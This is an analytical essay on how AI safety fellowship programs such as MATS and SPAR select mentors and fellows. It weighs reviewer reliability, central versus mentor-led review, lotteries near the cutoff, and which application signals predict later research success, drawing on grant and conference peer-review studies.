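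MATS generally accepted every mentor applicant with an average rating of 7 or higher. It also accepted some with ratings between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research areas and offset possible biases among the advisers. For returning mentors, ratings from earlier fellows and MATS staff helped determine the number of places. MATS made at least one exception, accepting a late applicant who was very prominent in the field.

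The process produced 38 mentors and 77 fellows. MATS accepted 61% of prospective mentors in oversight and control and 57% in evaluations, but only 29% in interpretability. Half of the advisers worked on interpretability, so they don't seem to have favored their own field, though specialists may judge their own field more harshly. Accepted interpretability mentors received more fellows, about 2.6 each compared with 1.3 for governance mentors.

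Kidd reports that MATS accepted all prospective mentors for summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, and a commenter who counted 55 mentors on MATS's website estimated the acceptance rate at 47%. Becoming a mentor is still far less competitive than becoming a fellow.

SPAR has also become more selective about mentors. According to an older page, *Information on being a mentor*, SPAR expected to host every proposed project that met its guidelines. It now usually looks for mentors with research experience equivalent to that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and expects junior researchers to propose projects close to their existing work.

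The 12 MATS advisers were originally anonymous. A reader objected that outsiders couldn't really judge the process from figures such as the number of advisers who worked on AI control, and asked for more specific information or, ideally, names, which would also let people hold the advisers to account for their choices. MATS replied that it had promised not to reveal the advisers' identities without their consent, and that anonymity let them rate colleagues honestly without fear of reprisals, as in academic peer review. The reader answered that anonymous peer review is a recent practice with a poor record, and suggested letting each adviser choose whether to be named.

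MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers, with their agreement, and five more it had added for summer 2025. Outsiders can now see whose views may have shaped the choice of mentors, but not how anyone voted. That seems a fair compromise, since publishing individual ratings would discourage honest criticism in a small field. One remaining problem is that some advisers, such as Nanda, are also MATS mentors. MATS disregards advisers' ratings of themselves, but they can still rate people who compete with them for places, unless they or MATS treat that as a conflict of interest.

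### The case for letting mentors choose

Mentors know what their projects need. SPAR's mentors often look for a specific background, such as economics or experience with fine-tuning, so a strong applicant can still be a poor fit for a project. A general rubric would have to leave out these requirements or apply them to every applicant.

A mentor can also judge whether they are the right person to help. One mentor on the *Founding and Field-Building* page of MATS's website cares less about publications than about the fellow's excitement for the project and whether the mentor's knowledge would be useful. Central reviewers can look for enthusiasm, but they know less about what each mentor can offer.

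Choosing a fellow may also make a mentor more committed. SPAR mentors spend two to ten hours a week on supervision, and some later hire their fellows or invite them back. A mentor who had no say in the choice might give up sooner when a project goes badly. This is plausible, but no program has published a comparison of fellows chosen by their mentors and fellows assigned to them.

### The case against

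When every mentor sets their own standard, admission depends partly on which mentors an applicant chooses. Some variation in standards is useful because projects need different skills, but the rest is unfair to applicants. Telling the two apart requires several mentors to judge the same applicants independently.

Some mentors and projects attract far more applicants than others. In summer 2026, MATS streams received between 51 and 396 applications each. The most popular stream ranked five of its 396 applicants (1.3%), while another ranked 13 of 60 (22%). At SPAR, the most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR attributes this difference partly to high-profile mentors and prestigious organizations. It marks less competitive projects with a badge, though the badge itself can attract more applicants.

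Crowding can make decisions worse as well as harder to predict. A mentor who spends three minutes on each of 396 applications needs about 20 hours to read them all, before any interviews. This workload is a strong argument for some central review, even if staff judge research potential less well than mentors do.

According to the unsigned analysis, five MATS streams ranked none of their applicants. Together they had received 1,041 applications, 11% of the total. At least one of the five had dropped out of the program. Mentors need to be free to reject everyone, but a program could offer the applicants another stream when that happens.

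Mentor selection can also leave out applicants whom mentors wanted. Yeedrag applied to five SPAR projects, interviewed with two mentors and was rejected from all five. Both mentors got in touch to ask whether yeedrag had been accepted, and were surprised to learn of the rejections. There had apparently been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag joined the program after talking to Kairos. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a program could catch such mistakes by asking mentors to confirm the rejection of anyone they interviewed.

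### Central and mentor-led admission compared

MATS's summer 2026 process combined the two approaches. MATS could reject applicants in a central review, but only a stream could admit them. This limits how many applications mentors have to read and leaves the final judgment to specialists. Its main weakness is that a mistake in the central review can eliminate someone before any specialist sees the application.

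*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* provides the best available comparison, based on mentors' ratings of fellows from before and after MATS added partial central review in winter 2026.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

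According to the page's text, there was no clear improvement and about 25–35% of fellows were highly rated, but its table shows a rise from 25% to 40% when central review began. That rise is larger than chance alone would usually produce. However, both winter cohorts did better than both summer cohorts, so comparing winter with winter is fairer. The increase between winters, from 33% to 40%, could easily be due to chance.

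Even a clear rise in mentors' ratings would be hard to attribute to central review, because the mentors, applicants and program size also changed. Mentors may also have rated fellows generously because they had helped choose them. A better comparison would have outside researchers grade the fellows' finished work without knowing how each fellow got in. MATS could do this for summer 2026 by comparing fellows who advanced on their composite scores with those who reached mentors by another route.

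## Disagreement between reviewers

An application's result may depend on who reads it, whether the judges are mentors, staff or software. Reliability measures how far independent judges of the same applications agree. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from differences between readers or from chance. If single readers' scores have a reliability of 0.30, then 30% of the variation in those scores reflects something the readers see in common, and the expected correlation between two readers who grade the same pool is also 0.30.

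### Why readers disagree

Because of random error, a reader who gives one applicant a 6 and another an 8 might give both a 7 a week later.

One reviewer might give two applicants a 6 and an 8, while a stricter reviewer gives them a 4 and a 6. This difference doesn't affect the ranking if both reviewers grade everyone, but if each grades half of the pool, the stricter reviewer's applicants score two points lower than they would have with the other reviewer.

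Another reader might give the two applicants an 8 and a 6, because the first is a mathematician and this reader wants one. The readers then want different things, which is reasonable if each is choosing a fellow for their own project, but a problem if they are supposed to apply one standard for the program.

### What more readers can and can't fix

Averaging several readers' scores reduces random error. If one reader has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* readers:

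*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With three readers and a correlation of *r* = 0.30 between their scores, the reliability of the average score is 0.90/1.60, or about 0.56. Averaging keeps the variation that the readers share and divides the rest by the number of readers. Out of 100 units of variation in one reader's scores, 30 are shared and 70 are not. With three readers, the 70 shrink to about 23, so the shared 30 make up 56% of the 53 that remain.

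*Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) shows how to calculate the expected number of wrong choices from reliability. The last column below applies this method to a program that selects a tenth of its applicants, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

| Readers | Reliability of their average | Selected people who belong in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | About 35% |
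| 3 | 0.56 | About 51% |
| 10 | 0.81 | About 69% |

Random selection would give 10% of the places to people in the true top tenth, so even one reader helps a lot. But with three readers, about half of the places still go to people outside that group.

These figures are a best case because they assume that the variation common to all readers comes only from ability. Suppose that 20 of the 30 common units are ability and the other 10 are fluent English, which all the readers reward without meaning to. Averaging three readers' scores raises ability's share of the variation from 20% to 38%, but also raises fluency's share from 10% to 19%. With an unlimited number of readers, reliability would be perfect, but fluency would still account for a third of the variation in scores.

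The same limit applies to language models. A program can have one model grade each application ten times and average the results. This reduces the model's random variation but not its biases.

### Grant applications

Research funders have studied reviewer agreement for longer than fellowships have, and their reviewers have the similar task of judging from a written application whether someone will do good research.

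*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study and covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging each application's three to five reviews raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability.

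Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, perhaps because they noticed more points on which informed people differ, or because they received harder applications. Reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed about 6% less.

A smaller study, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. It found no agreement about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. This was partly because some reviewers were harsher than others. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), individual reviewers were consistent with themselves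 but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

However, the NIH had funded all 25 proposals, some immediately and others after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) uses data on complete sets of submissions to show that reliability estimates based only on the best proposals will often be zero because of range restriction. Across 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.34. Bartoš and Martinková estimate that if about three reviewers assessed each application and 18% were selected, at least 40% of those selected would not belong in the true top 18%.

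For fellowships, the 0.34 figure is the better guide to a first screen of all applicants. Pier and colleagues' result is closer to the situation of a mentor who chooses only among applicants who have already passed a screen.

Reviewers seem to agree more easily about weak applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for poorer applications and 33–35% for top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because most poor applications are far from the funding line, so a small difference of opinion can't move them across it. Even so, a program can be more confident when rejecting clearly weak applicants than when choosing among strong ones.

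### Conference papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two independent committees review the same papers. This measures disagreement in final decisions, made after reviewers have discussed each paper, as well as in individual scores. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger one in 2021.

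| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated its review. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the experiments, but decisions did not become noticeably less consistent.

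Beygelzimer and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the conference accepted more or fewer papers. The table's strictest threshold includes only papers chosen for talks or special mention.

| Share accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | If decisions were random |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 43% | 66% |
| 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| 3.1% | 89% | 97% |

At the strictest threshold, one committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, and they agreed on three. MATS's 5.7% offer rate falls between the last two rows. The comparison is loose because committees chose papers for talks partly on their appeal to a broad audience, and MATS uses tests and interviews as well as written materials. But the pattern suggests that luck has more influence on who gets in as programs become more selective.

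The organizers showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the reviewer described the paper as borderline, in 45% they sided with their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The measured disagreement may be slightly too high because, for 50 papers, the authors replied only to the reviews of the copy with the higher average score, which probably hurt the other copy's chances.

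The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. With three reviewers per committee, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of about 0.3 for a single reviewer, similar to the figure for grants. The estimate from Cortes and Lawrence's model is higher, at about 0.5, possibly because the model relies mainly on agreement within committees, whose members discussed the papers and may have moved toward each other's views. Earlier research by Pier's group found that discussion increased disagreement between separate panels. If a program's reviewers confer before scoring, they may therefore agree with each other more than they would with another group of reviewers.

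Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both scored papers by counting their references. They compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later and found almost no correlation (0.05) among 414 accepted papers. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. The correlation among accepted papers is probably low partly because their scores covered a narrow range, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

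### Fellowships and doctoral admissions

There is less evidence on selecting people. The closest comparison is the Marie Curie Actions, a European Union scheme that funds research fellowships and training, in which about three experts assess each proposal. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that independent assessments agreed very closely with each other and with the final score.

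High agreement can coexist with low reliability, so this result may not contradict the grant studies. One of the Norwegian funders had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores and the lowest reliability, because its reviewers gave most applications similar scores. Pina and colleagues suggest that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain the agreement. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers can give similar scores and still disagree about which proposal is best.

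*Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) examines 6,320 applications to a leading economics doctoral program. Referees rated the same applicant very differently, even though applicants chose their own referees. Referees who wrote for several applicants distinguished more sharply between them. The study measures disagreement between referees, not between admissions staff, but it means that an applicant's chances depend partly on which referee they ask.

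### What is known about AI safety programs

No AI safety program appears to have published a study in which two panels independently judged the same applicants, so the reliability of these programs' decisions is unknown.

In the unsigned analysis of MATS, the composite score had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the number of streams that ranked each person, among 791 Empirical applicants at the mentor stage in summer 2026. This correlation does not measure the reliability of MATS's selection. Streams need different skills, so some of the disagreement is intentional. People also applied to different numbers of streams, which limited how many could rank them.

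The number 0.25 also looks lower than it should because 644 of the 791 applicants were tied at zero. Even a composite that put every ranked applicant above every unranked one would reach only about 0.68.

MATS could use its existing data to better estimate how much of the disagreement between reviewers is noise. Many people apply to several streams in the same research area, so MATS could check how often streams with similar needs, such as two interpretability streams, rank the same applicant. This comparison would be imperfect because mentors who saw the same composite score did not judge independently.

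MATS could also copy the NeurIPS design and grade a random tenth of applications twice, which would be about 220 in a round like summer 2026. Since language models do the grading, the second grader should be a person or a different model. Rerunning the same model would make the process look more reliable than it is, because a model's repeated grades can match each other far more closely than they match other models' grades, as GPT-4's did in the Ghanaian hiring experiment. At ten minutes per application, a person would need about 37 hours.

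### Rubrics and calibration

A rubric tells readers what to look for and what each grade means, which can reduce disagreement about what the program wants. It requires little beyond the time to write it and find example answers for each grade. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and structured forms to help more than attempts to change reviewers' habits, but only modestly, since most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. They also cite a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training that found no clear evidence that any method works.

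A rubric can also lead readers to agree on the wrong grade. If it undervalues experience from other fields, every reader who follows it will underrate applicants with that experience. A program should therefore judge a rubric by how well its grades predict applicants' later work, as well as by how often readers agree.

Score calibration corrects for differences in how strictly reviewers score. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general severity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. A simpler version subtracts each reviewer's average from the scores they give. If a strict reviewer who averages 5 gives one applicant a 6, and a generous reviewer who averages 8 gives another a 7, the first applicant's adjusted score is +1 and the second's is −1.

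The adjustment takes almost no staff time, but it requires each reader to grade a fair number of randomly assigned applications. Otherwise, a reader who happens to get a strong batch will look generous, and the adjustment will lower good applicants' scores.

The gains from calibration depend on how much readers differ in severity. In the 2014 NeurIPS model, severity accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, and removing it would raise a single reviewer's reliability from 0.46 to 0.50. In the Norwegian data, removing it reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Calibration is worth doing because it takes little effort, but most disagreement remains afterward.

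### Extra readers near the cutoff

Additional readings reduce random error more dependably, but they take time. Suppose a program has 2,000 applicants, wants the best 200, and each reading takes ten minutes. Two more readings of every application would take about 670 hours, or 200 hours if limited to the 600 applications with the highest first scores.

Bartoš and Martinková note that most wrong decisions fall close to the selection boundary, which is the argument for concentrating effort there. But one reading may not show who is close. If a single reader's reliability is 0.30 and only the top 600 applicants on the first score are read again, about three in ten of the best 200 would never get another reading. A less reliable first reading therefore requires rereading a larger group.

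Mistakes near the cutoff also matter least, because the person wrongly rejected is usually only slightly better than the person accepted instead. At some point, another reading of an application takes more of the reviewers' time than the small improvement in selection justifies.

### Drawing lots among close applicants

Pier and her co-authors recommend a modified lottery for research grants, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. Reviewers would eliminate the weaker proposals, and the funder would choose at random among the rest. A more cautious version would also accept the clearly strongest proposals and draw lots only for those near the cutoff.

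A lottery discards information. Unless the scores are worthless, the person with the higher score is more likely to be the better applicant, however small the gap. The figures below show how much that information is worth with three readers and a reliability of 0.56.

| Gap between two applicants' average scores | Chance that the higher scorer is really better |
|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 53% |
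| 0.5 standard deviations | 66% |
| 1 standard deviation | 79% |

For the smallest gap, following the scores is barely better than choosing at random. If a program drew lots among everyone within 0.1 standard deviations of the cutoff and accepted half of them, the average ability of those accepted would be about 0.04 standard deviations lower than if it had followed the scores. If it drew lots among everyone within 0.5 standard deviations, the loss would be about 0.19. The objection is therefore strong against choosing at random among all applicants who pass a basic screen, but weak against a lottery in a narrow band.

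In return for that small loss, a lottery keeps a bias shared by all the reviewers from deciding every close case the same way. Cortes and Lawrence similarly point out that inconsistent decisions at least do not always exclude the same type of paper. A lottery also saves the time reviewers would spend arguing over differences they can't reliably detect, and it lets a program compare similar applicants who did and did not get a place.

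A program could keep more of the information in the scores by giving higher scorers a better chance in the draw. It could also add a fourth reader before the draw, but that would raise the reliability only from 0.56 to 0.63.

At a program like MATS, a lottery would fit better in central review than in the final choice of fellows. Staff could draw lots among applicants just above and below the cutoff to fill the last places in mentor review, and mentors would still decide whom they wanted to work with. A lottery for final offers would ignore mentors' differing needs.

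## What predicts success as a researcher

Reviewers can agree with one another and still pick the wrong people. To learn whether its selection signals predict later performance (their predictive validity), a program has to define good performance and then compare its fellows' applications with what the fellows went on to do.

### Measures of success

Programs mostly judge fellows' success by mentors' evaluations, publications and jobs. Mentors' evaluations are available first and come from someone who watched the fellow work. But mentors have usually chosen the fellows they rate, they score by different standards, and they see only a few months of each fellow's career.

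MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a page of the unsigned analysis of MATS, reports the weighted sum of these ratings that captures the most variation between fellows. In four cohorts, the weights were nearly equal and the sum captured 60% to 69% of the variation. The share would be a little over 25% if the four ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. The figures imply an average correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

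The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every rating. That may be right, but the ratings would also move together if people who know the field well tend to do better research. The ratings are less interchangeable than the analysis suggests. The second-largest component is listed as 10–15% of the variation in the text but 21–23% in the table, which is nearly as much as one rating contributes.

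Kidd believes that fellows have improved, but the ratings are too imprecise to tell. The average rose by 0.32 points out of 10 between summer 2024 and winter 2026, with an uncertainty interval from about zero to 0.7.

Publications are easier to verify but take time. The table combines the analysis's counts for fellows who left after the main program with its counts for those who apparently continued into an extension.

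| Cohort | Fellows tracked | With at least one publication |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 73 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 59% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 14% |

The fall is mostly due to the time each group had to publish, which was about two years for the first and six months for the last. Publication counts also exclude research that companies and governments keep private, and they give equal weight to minor and important papers.

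Whether participants later get jobs is the measure of success closest to the programs' purpose. But employers see the fellowship on an applicant's résumé and may speak to the mentor, so a job offer partly reflects the program's original decision to select that person. Offers also depend on how many positions are open.

MATS has a fourth measure of success, reviewers' grades of a research plan that each fellow writes during the program. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the rank correlation between these grades and mentors' evaluations was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The correlation with whether a fellow later published was between -0.03 and 0.08. Because these correlations are weak, a signal that predicts one measure of success may be useless for predicting another.

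### CodeSignal scores and mentors' evaluations

The analysis's page on CodeSignal, the coding assessment MATS used until winter 2026, compares scores with admission decisions and mentors' later evaluations. It gives no intervals for the correlations, so those in the last column are calculated from the number of fellows.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows evaluated | Correlation with evaluations | 95% interval |
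|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 499 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | -0.11 | -0.36 to 0.16 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | -0.18 | -0.40 to 0.05 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | 0.02 | -0.21 to 0.25 |

Higher scorers were clearly more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate them more highly afterward. Each cohort's data alone are compatible with a relation from moderately negative to weakly positive. Together, the cohorts give a correlation of about -0.09, with an interval from -0.23 to 0.05, so any positive relation among admitted fellows is probably very weak.

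The coding scores didn't predict the ratings closest to engineering either, with correlations from -0.12 to 0.08 for domain skill and research execution. In summer 2025, their correlation with AI safety knowledge was -0.33. These results make rising coding scores weak evidence of better research, though Kidd has cited them as a sign that fellows are improving.

### Why the test could still be useful

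The analysis treats these results as significant evidence against using CodeSignal to score applicants. But mentors evaluate only the people they admitted, and this range restriction may make the test look less predictive than it is among all applicants.

The formula applied to the five-hour engineering task also works in reverse. If *r* is now the correlation among admitted fellows, and *U* is the spread of scores in the whole pool divided by the spread among those admitted, the estimated correlation in the pool is

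*rU* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²).

A correlation of 0.15 is inside the interval for winter 2024–25. If scores in the pool are twice as spread out, *U* is 2, and the formula gives 0.30/√1.0675, or 0.29. That would be nearly as high as the correlation for the average ability test in ordinary hiring.

The real correction is probably smaller. The analysis doesn't give the spread of scores, but AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 mean that MATS admitted many people with unremarkable scores. If scores followed a bell curve, the spread among admitted fellows would be roughly 85–95% of the pool's, and the correction would raise 0.15 only to 0.16–0.18.

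Coding scores may not follow such a distribution. When MATS first used CodeSignal, in winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. The test can't distinguish between people with perfect scores. Even so, this formula can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one.

Selecting on several qualities at once can completely hide a positive relation between one of them and performance. Mentors tend to accept a weak coder only if the person is outstanding in some other way. Suppose applicants score 0, 1 or 2 for coding and for research judgment, and all nine combinations are equally common. The program admits anyone whose two scores total at least 3. Performance is the coding score plus either two or three times the judgment score.

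| Admitted applicant | Coding | Judgment | Performance, judgment doubled | Performance, judgment tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

If judgment counts twice as much as coding skill, the correlation between coding skill and performance is 0.45 among all applicants and exactly 0 among the three admitted. If it counts three times as much, the correlations are 0.32 and -0.19. In both cases, the better coder performs better when two people have equal judgment, but someone who studied only the admitted applicants would conclude that coding skill was useless or harmful.

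The correlation among fellows is some evidence of how much weight a test deserves. If a very selective program gave coding the right weight, the correlation would be close to zero, because each weak coder it admitted would have just enough other strengths to compensate. A clearly negative correlation would suggest that coding counted for too much. MATS's combined figure of -0.09 is therefore mild evidence for giving the test less weight, but it doesn't show that the right weight is zero.

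One mentor's experience in winter 2023–24 also suggests caution about dropping the test. The mentor accepted several low scorers and rejected one applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one. In a later survey, the mentor wished the applicants had had more programming experience.

Physicists have had the same argument about the GRE, a standardized test for admission to graduate school. A paper by Miller and colleagues in *Science Advances* concluded that GRE scores don't help predict who completes a physics PhD. Weissman (2020), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, replied that the paper had many statistical errors, including range restriction and a bias like the one in the example above. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) uses simulations to examine another common criticism, that some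 successful scientists had low scores. Such cases are expected if performance depends on several qualities, so they don't show the test is worthless.

### What the rest of the application adds

The page on mentor evaluations combines coding scores with education, experience and, from summer 2025, reviewers' grades. Together, these measures explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in evaluations in the three cohorts, or about 0%, 25% and 13% after the standard adjustment for the number of predictors.

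Most of the improvement after the first cohort probably came from the reviewers, who graded research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares these grades with a language model's count of the skills on each résumé at each of three levels of expertise.

| Predictors | Variance explained, summer 2025 (86 fellows) | Variance explained, winter 2026 (59 fellows) |
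|---|---|---|
| Four grades from human reviewers | 16% | 18% |
| Three counts from a language model | 5% | 6% |
| Both | 20% | 21% |

Random numbers would explain about 5% and 7% of the variance in the two cohorts if they replaced the human grades, and about 4% and 5% if they replaced the counts. The grades therefore contain information about success, while the counts may contain almost none. After adjustment, the grades explain about 12% of the variance in each cohort, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, similar to the validity of work samples in ordinary hiring.

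In summer 2026, MATS relied on grades from language models. These grades draw on much more than the three counts, so the comparison isn't a fair test of them. The analysis had no mentor evaluations from that cohort, so it can't show whether the language models' grades predict performance as well as the human grades did.

The analysis concludes that a rubric can at most identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. The claim about the top fifth fits the evidence fairly well, but a rubric's ability to identify people who are unlikely to succeed is untested, because mentors never evaluated the applicants at the bottom of the pool.

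### Publication record

According to the analysis's overview of several cohorts, reviewers' grades for publication record are the clearest signal to keep, because they predict both mentors' evaluations and later publications. This is plausible, since someone who has finished a paper has shown they can do so and may have another under way.

The evidence is weaker than the overview suggests. Reviewers gave this grade in only two cohorts. The overview cites the page on mentor evaluations, which singles out research independence and doesn't mention publication record in its conclusions.

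The page on publications reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for models that predict which fellows publish, but these models use several features. The summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 models did not include a grade for publication record, and they did about as well (0.72 and 0.76) as the two later models that did include it (0.78 and 0.75).

These figures are also in-sample, meaning that each model was tested on the same people it was fitted to. The summer 2025 model covers just 21 fellows, 10 of whom had published. By a rough calculation, a model fitted to seven columns of random numbers would reach an AUC above 0.8 in a group that small, and about 0.7 for the 87 fellows of winter 2026. The reported AUCs are therefore little or no better than noise could produce.

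The sample of 21 seems unrepresentative as well. The page counts each person under the last cohort they joined, which apparently leaves out the 75 summer 2025 fellows who continued into an extension. Of the fellows who continued, 63% had published, compared with 48% of the others, and the two earlier cohorts show the same pattern.

MATS can reasonably keep asking about publications, since the question takes little time to answer. Weighting the answers heavily would be harder to justify on this evidence, and would favor applicants whose earlier supervisors gave them a publishable project.

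### Longer studies and other programs

Economics departments have followed applicants for longer. Bai and colleagues used public information to track people who applied to a leading doctoral program between 2013 and 2015 until they took academic jobs, usually five or six years after admission. Their sample included applicants who studied elsewhere, which avoided much of the range restriction in MATS's data.

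Bai and colleagues gave each applicant an objective score based on the GRE and a subjective score based on referees' ratings and the wording of their letters. Both scores were correlated with getting an assistant professorship in a top-ten department. After they controlled for the rank of the applicant's doctoral program, only the subjective score was still correlated with this outcome. People who know an applicant's work can apparently recognize something that tests don't measure.

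A degree from an elite US college had a larger effect than either score. These colleges are selective, so their graduates may be stronger. But hiring committees may also value the college's name, in which case the outcome partly measures prestige. The same problem would affect a study that counted jobs at well-known AI companies as success.

Two earlier studies cited by Bai and colleagues show how results can depend on the sample. Krueger and Wu studied applicants to a top economics department and found that GRE scores predicted job placement. Athey and colleagues studied students already enrolled in top departments and found little effect. Range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among admitted students, would produce this difference, though the studies differ in other ways.

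Student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have tested how well their own selection works. Organizers at Yale had noticed that some people they had barely accepted into their fellowship became extremely engaged. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports no correlation between interview scores and fellows' later involvement in the group, but the intervals are very wide, for example from -0.67 to 0.66 in spring 2020. Commenters pointed out that range restriction could also hide a relation, since the data only cover people who were accepted. The organizers replied that in some rounds they had accepted most of the people they interviewed.

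The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) got a more encouraging result from a single term. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher performed about 0.6 standard deviations better in its introductory fellowship. Nearly all of the predictive power came from the interview and prior knowledge of effective altruism. Grades for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment didn't help predict performance. However, the interview was a group discussion, as was much of the fellowship, so it worked much like a work sample and may not predict anything beyond how well someone takes part in discussions.

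One small dataset covers AI safety researchers directly. LawrenceC, who writes about the field online, collected a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of the promise of 60 junior researchers. The average rating hardly changed over time, but individual ratings rose or fell by about a point out of ten. The two who eventually did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". These are one person's recollections, so they can only illustrate how uncertain first impressions are.

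*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* suggests that research taste is hard to judge early because almost everyone starts with poor ideas and improves with practice. It also suggests that people who do badly in one job can do well in a similar one with a different manager or team. The essay's examples are all researchers who overcame early setbacks, so they don't show how often early doubts turn out to be right.

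### Choosing people who will succeed or people the program will help

Even a perfect forecast of success would not be enough to decide whom to admit, because the applicants most likely to succeed may not be the ones the program helps most. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of a research career without the fellowship and a 90% chance with it, while another has a 20% chance without it and a 50% chance with it. The first is more likely to succeed, but the fellowship raises that person's chances by 10 percentage points and the second's by 30. Admitting the second is the better choice unless the first applicant's career would be worth more than three times as much.

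MATS believes that differences of this size are common. It has argued that most of its expected impact comes from finding and developing the most promising applicants, and has said that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Mentors' time is scarce. Nearly all mentors in winter 2023–24 said that another fellow would have taken time from their own projects.

Kidd gives further reasons for taking the strongest applicants. MATS aims to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if they would have got there without it. People with a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organization, would presumably take it instead of joining MATS. Mentors are volunteers, and the best ones only want to work with the most talented applicants.

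An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programs drew the opposite conclusion from the uneven distribution of impact. The most impressive applicants are the most likely to enter the field without a program, so a program may make the most difference to people near the cutoff. And a placement adds to the field only if the employer couldn't otherwise have hired someone equally good.

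This is a strong objection to using alumni success as evidence of a program's value, but it doesn't show that MATS should admit weaker applicants. A small improvement in an exceptional career could be worth more than a large one in an ordinary career. Someone who enters the field a year earlier also contributes an extra year of work, which matters a great deal if the time left to make AI safe is short.

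Among winter 2023–24 fellows, 24% expected that they would have done alignment research without a mentor if they hadn't joined the program, 13% that they would have done it with one, and 21% that they would have worked on something else at a technology company. In a survey of earlier alumni, 35% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The evaluator argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, but their willingness to work unpaid for a few months doesn't show that they would have found a good mentor.

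In another MATS survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. The figure combines respondents who had a slight doubt with those who were fairly sure. Fellows also can't observe what they would have done otherwise, and a larger survey wouldn't fix that.

### Studies that could settle the question

None of the 17 programs in the audit had published results for a comparison group, even though all reject most applicants. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, has since said it will try to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort.

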